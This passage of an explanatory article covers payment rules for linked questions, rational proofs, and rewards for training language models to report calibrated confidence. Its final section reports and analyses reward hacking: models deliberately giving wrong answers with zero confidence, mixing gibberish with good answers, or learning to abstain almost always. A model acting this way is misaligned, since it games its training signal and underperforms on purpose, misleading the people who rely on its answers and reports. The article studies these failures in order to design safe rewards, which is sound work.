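| 0.600 (honest) | 1.660 | **1.000** | **2.510** |
| 0.725 | **1.676** | 0.941 | 2.494 |
| 0.850 | 1.660 | 0.766 | 2.448 |

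By the time the respondent sees the follow-up, πᵢ(q) is a positive constant, so even a respondent who lied on the first question does best to answer the follow-up honestly. Correlation doesn't change this, because the follow-up payment doesn't depend on which option occurs. In the correlated example, the best follow-up report is 0.6, the honest answer.

The rule also works with any strictly proper score for either question. Ling and Manek could prove joint properness only for the quadratic rule and for rules built by multiplying with it. They say that whether other jointly proper rules exist is perhaps the greatest open question. Inverse-probability weighting produces many others, at least when every follow-up has a positive chance.

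Without that condition, the respondent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the asker follows up on each option with its reported probability, and the respondent is certain that an option is false. If it reports 0, the asker never asks about that option and the respondent loses the expected payment for its follow-up. It does better by reporting one in a million, which barely lowers its expected payment on the first question and gives it a one-in-a-million chance of a follow-up score multiplied by a million.

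The asker can prevent this by using the report to choose the follow-up 90% of the time and picking one at random otherwise. With two follow-ups, each then has at least a 5% chance, and no score gets multiplied by more than 20. The same mixture makes it safe to choose the follow-up by a cut-off. The follow-up on the chosen side of the cut-off has a 95% chance and a multiplier of 1.05, while the other has a 5% chance and a multiplier of 20. The drawback is that the asker asks the less useful question 5% of the time.

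On average, the respondent earns as much as if the asker had asked every follow-up and paid for each one. An asker with n follow-ups can reduce the cost to that of a single question by dividing each follow-up payment by n. Scaling the payments by a constant like this keeps the incentive to answer honestly, as long as the asker fixes the constant in advance.

The variance is harder to remove. A perfect answer to a follow-up with a 1% chance pays 100 points, or 50 after halving. This doesn't matter to a respondent who cares only about the expected score, but someone who dislikes risk may change the first report to make the possible payments more even. Experimenters often handle risk aversion by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. But with multipliers of up to 20, the total can reach 21 points, so each point can be worth at most a 4.8% chance of the prize. When the respondent is a model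 in training, large, rare rewards make the training signal noisy.

### Longer chains

Ling and Manek extend their rule to three questions by replacing 1 + s with C + S, where S is the payment for the last two questions under the two-question rule and C is a constant large enough to keep the sum positive. Repeating this step extends the rule to longer chains. They hypothesise that payments grow only linearly with the length of the chain, which would be a great improvement on scaling up the payments for earlier questions.

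Their construction can't achieve this. In a chain of two questions, a respondent who is certain and right about both earns 2 points. One who is certain and wrong about the first question but right about the follow-up loses 2 points, so C has to be more than 2, and being right about all three questions then earns more than 4 points. By the same reasoning, being right about four questions earns more than 8. The largest gains and losses at least double with each added question, so in a chain of ten they exceed 512 points when a perfect score on the last question is worth 1. At a cent per point, the multiplicative rule would pay a respondent who is right throughout a little over $5, whereas scaling would cost $788 for ten questions with two options each if the last one is worth a cent.

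With inverse-probability weighting, the asker divides each score by the chance of reaching that question, which is the product of the chances at every earlier step. If there are two possible follow-ups at each step and the asker also halves the payment each time, ten questions cost at most 10 points on average, so the average cost can grow linearly with the number of questions. But individual payments vary widely. If the odds at every step are 90 to 10, a respondent who always gets the likelier follow-up is paid half a percent of the ordinary score on the tenth question, while one who always gets the unlikelier follow-up is paid almost two million times the ordinary score. For a perfect answer, the payment on the tenth question averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 99.

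### Many small questions about one belief

Echenique and Prasad keep the payments small by paying only for the last question. Their method suits an asker who wants to learn one belief, the respondent's probability for each of n possible events, by having the respondent choose between pairs of bets.

Finding each probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, then paying out the final choice, does not ensure honest answers. A respondent can act as if the last event were almost certain and end by taking the largest sure amount on the list.

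Their solution uses a third strictly proper rule, the spherical rule, which pays the probability reported for the actual outcome divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. For a report of 70% yes and 30% no, it pays 0.92 if the answer is yes and 0.39 if it is no. Each possible belief thus has its own bet, and because the rule is proper, the respondent most values the bet attached to its true belief.

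The asker tracks all the beliefs consistent with the answers so far. In each round it offers the bets attached to two of them, and the respondent's choice rules out some of the remaining beliefs. The last two bets offered to an honest respondent are therefore both close to its favourite, and since no bet on the menu is worth more to it than the favourite, it can't gain much by lying. If the remaining beliefs all lie within a distance λ of the truth, with each belief rescaled to length 1, the possible gain is at most λ²/2, which is 0.0002 when λ is 0.02.

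The guarantee is approximate and holds only with high probability. But Echenique and Prasad show that a respondent who exploits the remaining gain from misreporting still reports something close to its true belief. The number of questions grows roughly with n to the power 3/2, times logarithmic factors. In an exactly honest version, the respondent compares the best bet so far with every other bet on a fine grid, but the number of questions then grows exponentially with n.

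### Later questions that reward the right first answer

An asker can also design the payment for the second question so that it doesn't change the best answer to the first. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment in which subjects state a probability and then their confidence that it is within three percentage points of the correct value. The experimenter draws a random number x. If x is no higher than the stated confidence, the subject wins a prize if the probability is within that range. In the standard version of this method, the subject otherwise wins the same prize with probability x. A subject whose true confidence is c then has a (1 + c²)/2 chance of winning. This chance rises with c, so subjects should give the answer they are most confident in, which is also the best answer without the second question.

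*No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) studies workers who label data and can revise their labels after seeing a reference answer that is sometimes wrong. A badly designed payment rule could lead them to guess first and then copy the reference. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule makes workers answer honestly in both stages.

Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, link questions to learn something the asker couldn't otherwise find out. Their respondent expects to receive private information before the outcome is known, and the asker wants to learn about both the respondent's current belief and the information to come. In the protocol from their earlier working paper, *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information*, the respondent's first choices determine the menu from which it finally picks a payment.

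For example, suppose someone with a belief of 0.5 can either take a sure 75 cents or bet later, winning $1 if the bet is correct. The later bet is worth 90 cents to her if she expects news that will move her belief to 0.1 or 0.9, but only 50 cents if she expects no news. The asker can therefore infer from her choice something about what she expects to learn, and she has no reason to misrepresent it.

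### Cutting the link

Sometimes the asker can do without a special payment rule, because it can stop the first report from affecting what the respondent earns later.

A questioner can ask every follow-up, whatever the first report was. Scoring each answer separately with a proper scoring rule is then enough to reward honesty. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, point to experiments on games in which subjects predict the other player's response to every move they could make, not just the one they made. They also note that a researcher who asks for the subject's entire belief can pay at random for either the decision or the belief without distorting either. Both approaches become tiring when there are many possibilities. If each question has two possible follow-ups, covering every path through a chain of ten questions takes 1,023 questions.

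Paying for one question chosen at random does not remove the link between the questions if the first answer still determines which question is asked second, as Pęski and Stewart also point out.

The asker can instead pick the follow-up at random, ignoring the report. An additive payment then rewards honesty and the respondent answers only two questions, but the asker can't adapt the follow-up to the first answer. An experimenter who studies choices can keep some of this ability to adapt by fixing the choice that will count before the session and handing it to the subject in a sealed envelope. The experimenter can then base each question on earlier answers, and treats the answers as instructions for making the choice in the envelope. The subject can't change what is inside, so misleading instructions only risk getting her something she doesn't want. If her answers don't cover that choice,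 she can make it herself when the experimenter opens the envelope.

Keeping the follow-up secret until subjects have answered the first question also works, but probably only once. Pęski and Stewart doubt that it helps in experiments with repeated rounds, and they consider it misleading if subjects wrongly believe they can treat the first decision in isolation. It doesn't work for training a language model, because training repeats the sequence many times and reinforces whichever first answers lead to high total rewards.

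Finally, the asker can give the follow-up to someone else. The first respondent then earns nothing from it and has no reason to steer the choice of follow-up. This doesn't work if the follow-up is about something only the first respondent knows, such as its reasons, or if the two respondents share their earnings. Two copies of a language model count as separate respondents only if training credits each answer with only its own score.

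When several respondents answer the same question in turn, the asker can pay each of them for improving on the previous report. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes this scheme, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets. Each respondent receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Subtracting the old score keeps the asker from paying twice for the same information, and it doesn't affect the incentive to be honest because the old report is already fixed. If a respondent can return for a second turn, its reports are linked again, because it may profit from misleading the others first and correcting them later.

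| Design | Is honesty exactly optimal? | Variance of payments | Cost in longer chains | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive payment with a larger first score | No, but the asker can limit the error | Low on later questions, high on the first | Grows exponentially | Easy |
| Multiplicative quadratic rule | Yes, if the outcomes are independent | Moderate, with possible losses | Largest gains and losses at least double with each question | Hard |
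| Inverse-probability weighting | Yes, if every follow-up has a positive chance | High when some follow-ups are rare | Average can grow linearly, but variance grows exponentially | Moderate: rarer questions pay more |
| Paying only the last choice, with spherical bets | Nearly, for questions about one belief | Low | One payment, however many questions | Hard |
| Asking every follow-up | Yes | Low | Number of questions grows exponentially | Easy |
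| Picking follow-ups at random | Yes | Low | Grows linearly, but many questions are of little use | Easy |
| A different respondent for each follow-up | Yes, if respondents don't share earnings | Low | Grows linearly, with one more respondent per question | Easy |

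## Paying for a long computation one sub-question at a time

The payment rules so far need an outcome that the asker eventually observes. A question about the result of a long computation has no such outcome, and an asker who can't repeat the computation can't check the answer. Azar and Micali (2012) found in *Rational Proofs* that a proper scoring rule can still make the correct answer pay best.

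Papers on the subject call the respondent the prover and the asker the verifier. In an ordinary interactive proof, the asker questions a respondent it doesn't trust and accepts the answer only if the replies pass its checks. In a rational proof, the asker accepts the answer because any other answer would have earned the respondent less on average.

### Counting with a single test

Azar and Micali's main example is a formula with n true-or-false variables. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a fast way to count how many satisfy it.

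The respondent states the count, and the asker divides it by 2ⁿ to get a fraction q. The asker then tests one random assignment and scores q with the quadratic rule, counting a satisfying assignment as a yes. (Azar and Micali pay twice as much.) The true fraction p is the probability that a random assignment passes the test, so the respondent's expected score is highest when q = p.

For example, three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula "(A or B) and C". A respondent who reports three expects a score of 0.766, and one who reports two or four expects 0.750.

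The respondent knows the count, so the only uncertainty comes from the asker's draw. The asker learns almost nothing about the count from a single test, but the test makes the payment depend on the truth. Testing a thousand assignments would let the asker estimate the fraction to within about three percentage points, which is too imprecise to determine whether slightly more or slightly less than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. The scoring rule gives the respondent a reason to state the exact count, which answers that question.

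Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no ordinary one-message proof can do this. Azar and Micali show that the advantage disappears if the two sides can exchange many messages, because rational and ordinary proofs then cover the same problems.

### Why the last question must pay the most

Many computations take several layers of counting. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The gates in the bottom layer take the data as input, and every other gate takes the outputs of gates below it. The asker wants the output of the top gate.

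For a single gate, the asker can use the counting method, in which the respondent states how many of the gate's n inputs are 1, and the asker reads one input at random and pays the quadratic score. In a circuit with several layers, the asker can't read that input directly because it is the output of another gate. Instead, the asker asks the respondent how many of the lower gate's inputs are 1, works out that gate's output from the reply, and uses it to score the claim about the top gate. The asker then picks a random input of the lower gate and repeats the process until it reaches the data, where it reads a single bit.

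*Super Efficient Rational Proofs* (2013) develops rational proofs for askers whose running time grows only logarithmically with input size, which is too little time to read the whole input. Even with a fixed number of layers, threshold circuits can perform useful computations such as integer division.

The respondent can't steer the asker towards an easier question, because the asker picks every gate at random. But the questions are still linked, because each reply determines the outcome used to score the claim above it.

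Suppose every gate has ten inputs and outputs 1 if at least six of them are 1. Of the ten gates below the top one, three output 1, so the top gate outputs 0. Each of the other seven has five inputs equal to 1, one too few. An honest respondent expects a score of 0.79 for its claim about the top gate. A dishonest one can claim that all ten gates output 1 and, if the asker picks one of the seven, say that six of its inputs are 1. Its claim about the top gate always scores 1, the maximum. The lie about the lower gate lowers its expected score for that gate by 0.01, and it needs this lie 70% of the time. If the asker pays the same rate for both claims, the respondent gains 0.203 on average by lying, and the asker gets the wrong output.

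The remedy is to pay less for the higher claim. Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, generalise a technique from Azar and Micali's work on circuits and multiply the payment for the higher claim by

δ = Δ/(2b)

where Δ is the least that a wrong answer to the lower question loses, and b is the highest possible payment for the higher claim before scaling. A lie about the lower question can then raise the payment for the higher claim by at most Δ/2, but it costs at least Δ.

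For gates with n inputs, δ is 1/(2n²), or 1/200 in the example. The dishonest respondent now gains 0.001 on the claim about the top gate but loses 0.007 on the claim about the lower one. It therefore does best by answering the lower question honestly. The claim about the top gate is then tested against an honest answer, so the scoring rule rewards the true count there too.

Azar and Micali had already given a similar factor for a chain of counting questions with scores between 0 and 1. Starting from the lowest-level question, they multiply each successive payment by

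γ = Δ/(1 + Δ)

The sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals Δ, so the payments for all the higher questions combined can't make up for the smallest possible loss on the lowest question. With Δ = 0.01, each payment is 1/101 of the one below it.

Their proof sketch also has the asker pose the questions in that order, which doesn't work with a single respondent who remembers the earlier questions. The lower question reveals which random case the asker has drawn. When the respondent then makes the higher claim, it already knows the outcome that will be used to score that claim, so it can report that outcome with certainty instead of the true fraction. The respondent therefore has to make the higher claim before the draw, as in the layered protocol, but the weights can stay the same.

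The asker must pay the most for the last question, because its answer decides how the asker scores the one before. This is the reverse of a questionnaire where the first report selects the follow-up, which requires paying more for the earlier question. As a result, the claim the asker cares about pays very little. With three layers of ten-input gates, the claim about the top gate pays at most 1/40,000 as much as the claim about the bottom one.

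### When a wrong answer costs almost nothing

The least amount that a wrong final answer loses, compared with the best honest strategy, is called the utility gap. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, measure it with the asker's budget held fixed, since otherwise an asker could widen the gap just by paying more. (They state it upside down, so a protocol in which a wrong answer loses at least 1/100 has a utility gap of 100.)

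With a single ten-input gate, a wrong answer loses at least 0.01. In the three-layer circuit, overstating the top count by one loses only a four-millionth of the maximum payment for the bottom claim. When the task is to count assignments to 30 variables, a count that is off by one loses only about 10⁻¹⁸ of the maximum payment, so the asker would have to offer about $11.5 quadrillion to make that mistake cost one cent.

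A respondent that can compute for free will still give the right answer, because a wrong one pays less, even if only slightly. If computing costs money, the respondent compares that cost with the loss from guessing. Suppose counting the ones among 100 inputs costs one cent, and a free guess would be off by one. The guess loses 1/10,000 of the maximum payment, so the maximum payment has to be more than $100 to make counting worthwhile.

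In general, Campanelli and Gennaro multiply the reward by C/Δ, where C is the cost of the honest computation. This deters respondents who always answer wrongly, but a respondent who skips the work and is wrong only with probability ε may lose as little as εΔ. So with any fixed budget, some rare cheating can remain profitable.

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, criticise most work on rational proofs for ignoring the cost of computing when setting incentives. They point out that the precision required in some reports would be very expensive in practice.

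### Many quick guesses beat one honest answer

Even a very large payment may not elicit a correct answer if the respondent has many problems waiting. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) shows that a respondent can earn more by answering many problems quickly and wrongly than by answering one correctly.

Suppose 51% of assignments satisfy each formula in a long list, and the asker wants to know whether more than half do. A respondent can compute the fraction exactly or report 0.50, which is ten times as fast. Reporting 0.50 loses (0.51 − 0.50)² = 0.0001 per formula.

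| Strategy | Problems answered in the same time | Expected score per problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the fraction | 1 | 0.7501 | 0.7501 |
| Report 0.50 | 10 | 0.7500 | **7.5000** |

The guesser earns almost ten times as much, even though all ten of its answers are wrong. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

Even a random guess can pay well. In Campanelli and Gennaro's example, the respondent is asked to count the ones in a string of bits and instead names a random number between zero and the string's length. The expected payment is about two thirds of the maximum, whatever the true count is. Two random guesses therefore earn more on average than one honest answer, which can earn at most the maximum.

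Adding up separate payments for a fixed list of questions rewards honesty if the respondent already holds its beliefs. Here the respondent has to work to form its beliefs, and time spent on one question leaves less for the others, so the questions become linked even though the asker scores them separately.

The asker could subtract 0.75 from every score, so that a report of 0.50 earns nothing, but it would then have to collect money from respondents who end up with a negative score. Rough estimates would also still earn almost as much as exact answers. If the true fraction is 0.60, an exact answer earns 0.0100 after the subtraction and an estimate of 0.58 earns 0.0096, so ten rough estimates again earn almost ten times as much as one exact answer.

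Campanelli and Gennaro call a rational proof sequentially composable if a respondent can't earn more by spreading the effort of one honest answer over several problems, apart from a small tolerance. It is enough that the respondent's share of the honest reward never exceeds its share of the honest effort:

R̃/R ≤ C̃/C + ε

R and C are the reward and cost of an honest answer, R̃ and C̃ are those of any other strategy, and ε is the tolerance. In the table, the guesser gets 99.99% of the honest reward for 10% of the effort. To meet the condition, the payment rule would have to cut the guesser's reward to about 10% of the honest reward.

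Campanelli and Gennaro report that all earlier protocols based on scoring rules fail this test, because the reward falls too slowly as the answer gets worse. The protocols known to pass it give either a fixed reward or nothing. In the simplest one, the respondent submits 100 answers, and the asker recomputes one at random and pays only if the submitted answer is right. If guesses are almost never right, a respondent that computes ten answers and guesses the rest has about a 10% chance of being paid. With yes-or-no questions, half the guesses would be right, so the chance would be 55%.

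This protocol requires the asker to do one full computation per batch, whereas Campanelli and Gennaro's 2017 protocol only requires checking a single step. Suppose the computation takes a million steps. The respondent gives the final state of the machine, including the contents of its memory, and then the state halfway through. The asker picks the first or second half at random and asks for the state in the middle of that half. After about 20 rounds, the asker has two neighbouring states and checks whether one step leads from the first to the second. The asker pays the full amount if it does and nothing otherwise.

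If the final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error at every split, so the asker has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of finding an error. This makes the utility gap tiny for a single problem. But a respondent that does only a tenth of the steps before the questions begin has about a one-in-ten chance of payment, so ten such answers earn no more than one honest answer.

The result assumes that producing n correct steps takes at least n steps of work, and that the respondent finishes its work before the questioning starts. Without the second assumption, the respondent could invent states until the last round and then compute one correct step for the asker to check. It would do almost no work and lose the payment only about one time in a million.

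The asker could demand immediate replies, but network delay is likely to be longer than the time needed to compute one step. A better safeguard is to make the respondent commit to every state in advance by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record. The asker would then notice if the respondent changed a state later.

The 2015 paper proves a similar result for circuits with a regular layout, such as those that compute the fast Fourier transform. Campanelli and Gennaro don't know whether a protocol based on a scoring rule could be sequentially composable.

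### What a second respondent adds

A single respondent can adapt each reply to its earlier ones. Two respondents who can't communicate during the questioning have to agree on their replies beforehand, and the asker can compare their answers to catch inconsistencies. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study teams that cooperate in this way to maximise their total payment. How they divide the money doesn't matter, as long as the division doesn't depend on what happens during the questioning.

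Under standard assumptions, such teams can solve problems that no rational proof with a single respondent can. For some of these problems, a wrong answer costs the team a fixed share of the budget, however large the problem is. Two respondents and three rounds are always enough. The team gives its answer in the first round, the asker sends each respondent a question in the second, and they reply in the third.

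Chen and colleagues show that extra respondents don't help when the asker has only logarithmic time and the two sides exchange only a fixed number of bits. If the messages can be longer, adding a second respondent can replace a long exchange with a very short one.

If each question depends on the previous answer, cooperating respondents may still answer one question wrongly to earn more on the next. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), each respondent maximises only its own payment, so the asker can use one respondent to check another.

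In their example, the question is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. The first respondent either says no or supplies a colouring. If the first respondent supplies a colouring, the other must accept it or name two connected points with the same colour.

| What happens | First respondent gets | Second respondent gets |
|---|---|---|
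| First says that no colouring exists | $1 | Not asked |
| First gives a colouring, second accepts it | $2 | $1 |
| First gives a colouring, second names a real fault | $0 | $2 |
| First gives a colouring, second names a false fault | $2 | $0 |

The second respondent earns the most by accepting a valid colouring and exposing a faulty one. The first respondent can predict this, so it supplies a valid colouring if one exists and otherwise takes the $1. The asker needs to check at most two points.

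The scheme would fail if the two respondents shared their earnings. When no colouring exists, they earn $1 in total by answering honestly, but $3 if the first gives a faulty colouring and the second accepts it.

When the respondents have separate interests, the asker can safely let each question depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues also avoid scaling payments steeply between rounds, as protocols with one respondent or a cooperating team often must.

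Kong and colleagues also account for the effort of computing an answer. Two respondents run the same program separately, and each sends the asker the result, the running time and a fingerprint of the full record of the computation. If their reports match, the asker pays both a modest amount. If they differ, the asker questions both about parts of the record to decide who was honest, then pays the winner a much larger amount and the loser nothing.

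If two respondents agree to skip the work and send the same made-up result, each has an incentive to do the computation after all and collect the larger prize. When both behave rationally, the asker only has to compare two short reports, but the respondents must do extra computation to produce the fingerprint. The scheme works even if the respondents talk to each other, as long as they can't make a binding agreement to share the money.

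## Training a language model to give an answer and an honest confidence in it

When a language model answers a question and then says how confident it is, it answers two linked questions, because its answer determines what the confidence is about. If a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Canberra", the second question is whether "Canberra" is right. If it says "banana", the second question is whether "banana" is right, and the model can be completely certain that it isn't.

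Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and the model's stated confidence has no effect. Adding a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence, but if that score is the only reward, a model can get full marks by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Pęski and Stewart describe the same strategy in an exam, where a candidate who can't find the right option but knows that one option is wrong can choose that one and report that it is almost certainly wrong.

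Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The model gives a wrong answer because it is then sure to score well by reporting low confidence. Despite the name, the model need not intend it.

### Rewarding the right answer as well

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence. With a stated confidence of q, the model gets

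1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The reward for correctness is worth p on average, whatever confidence the model states, so q affects only the squared error and the best report is q = p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p), which leaves an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it gives Canberra a 60% chance, Sydney 30% and "banana" 0%, the three answers are worth 0.36, 0.09 and 0. With the squared-error penalty alone, they would be worth −0.24, −0.21 and 0, so both Sydney and "banana" would beat Canberra.

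Too much weight on the squared error can reward a model for giving an answer it knows is wrong. Doubling the weight changes the expected reward to 2p² − p, which is negative for p between 0 and 0.5. A model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being correct then does better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it, for a reward of 0. If the logarithmic rule replaces the squared error, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65.

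| Chance that the best answer is right | Squared error only | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

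If the squared error has weight k and the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. The largest weight that never makes deliberate failure the better strategy is therefore 1, but a weight of 1.1 does so only on questions where the best answer has less than a 9% chance of being correct.

The logarithmic rule has no safe weight if the model may state any confidence above zero, because the penalty for low confidence in a right answer has no limit. Setting a minimum confidence solves this. Tan and colleagues let the model state whole percentages and convert them so that the lowest possible confidence is 1/202. A weight of about 0.19 on the logarithmic score is then safe.

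The reward that Damani and colleagues chose is a rescaled version of an old rule, Healy's lopsided rule, which makes a respondent prefer questions whose answer is surely yes. The honest expected score under Healy's rule is ½(1 + p²). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives p², the honest expected score under the Damani reward. In this setting "yes" means "my answer is right", so the rule favours being right. Economists use the same rule when they elicit confidence by drawing a random number and give an honest subject a (1 + c²)/2 chance of a prize.

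A safe reward can still give a model little incentive to improve when its chance of success, p, is small. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², so raising p from 0 to 10% adds 0.01, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. Halving the weight on the squared error raises the gain to 0.055 but also halves the expected penalty for misstating confidence.

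### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs and needs facts from two of them. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each a third of the time, so the model would often lack the evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence in the answer.

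Calibration error is the gap between a group's stated confidence and its accuracy, averaged over ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The ranking column in the table gives the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, which test trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

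| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Squared error | Ranking | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

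The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. But the model trained on correctness alone is a weak comparison, because it was not trained to state a confidence. Its figures match those of a model that gives 100% confidence every time and is right 63% of the time.

A model that gave 62% confidence in every answer would do much better than that. It would have no calibration error and a squared error of about 0.24, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The trained model's squared error is only a little lower, at 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore comes from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones.

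On mathematics problems, the reward kept accuracy at 72.7%, compared with 72.9% when only correctness was rewarded, and lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the first is right, also reached 0.10 and was better at ranking answers (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues closed the gap in ranking by first showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%. The model often reasoned its way to the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. They attribute most of what looks like deliberate failure to a habit picked up from mathematics training, and one extra line in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

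The written analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

When the HotpotQA training was repeated with two other models, the new reward led to lower calibration error than rewarding correctness alone. The error was 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. For each model, accuracy under the two rewards differed by less than a percentage point.

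If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, honest confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets they were higher, so the model was still overconfident there.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards can't make deliberate failure pay. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If both change smoothly with c, the pair is safe exactly when two conditions hold:

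- The pair is a proper scoring rule, which requires f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 at every confidence between 0 and 1.
- As the confidence approaches 0, a right answer still pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the honest expected score G(p) convex. Its slope at any p is f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. Under a proper rule, f never decreases and g never increases as confidence rises, so the difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. If it is at least zero there, it is at least zero everywhere, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

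If G does fall somewhere, the model can earn more reward by mixing good answers with gibberish. Suppose its best answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the expected reward is higher at 10%. The model can give its best answer a quarter of the time and gibberish otherwise, always stating a confidence of 10%. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though the model gets only a quarter as many answers right as it could.

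A second way to derive the safe rewards starts from exams that let candidates leave a question blank. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that evaluating models for accuracy encourages them to make things up. They consider a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer has at least a 75% chance of being right.

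Imagine that the model enters the same answer in many such quizzes, one for every threshold t between 0 and 1. Its stated confidence c is an instruction to submit the answer wherever the threshold is below c and abstain everywhere else. If the asker gives the quiz with threshold t a weight of w(t), the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this form is safe, and that every safe reward has this form, apart from a constant added to f and an equal or smaller constant added to g. The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

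With the quizzes, the model also gains nothing by failing on purpose. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer, it can earn at most 0, by abstaining everywhere, and it can earn the same 0 by giving its best answer and stating no confidence in it.

Different weights penalize different mistakes more heavily. Under the hybrid, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 by stating 90% and 0.05 by stating 50%, whereas under the squared error it loses 0.04 in both cases. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to produce less confident models, so an asker worried about overconfidence can choose weights that penalize it more. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many responses had an invalid format.

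Some askers want a model to give up when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting from f and g their values at a chosen confidence t, below which they intend abstaining to be better. The real cut-off can be higher. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, an honest attempt with a chance p of success scores (p − t)² on average, while a wrong answer or abstention with confidence 0 scores t². Giving up therefore scores better until p reaches 2t, so an asker who wants a cut-off of 30% has to set t at 15%.

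### Models that learned to give up

Damani and colleagues first tested for the danger in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. When the reward combined correctness with the logarithmic score, the model soon answered −1 almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. When squared error replaced the logarithmic score, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

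The same logarithmic reward did no such damage on the modified HotpotQA questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error. But these figures come from questions that included all the evidence, where a model has the least incentive to give up.

Tan and colleagues looked at easy and hard questions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on two HotpotQA datasets and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath. For their own version of HotpotQA, they removed relevant sources in the same way and counted a question as hard if both sources were missing.

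| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
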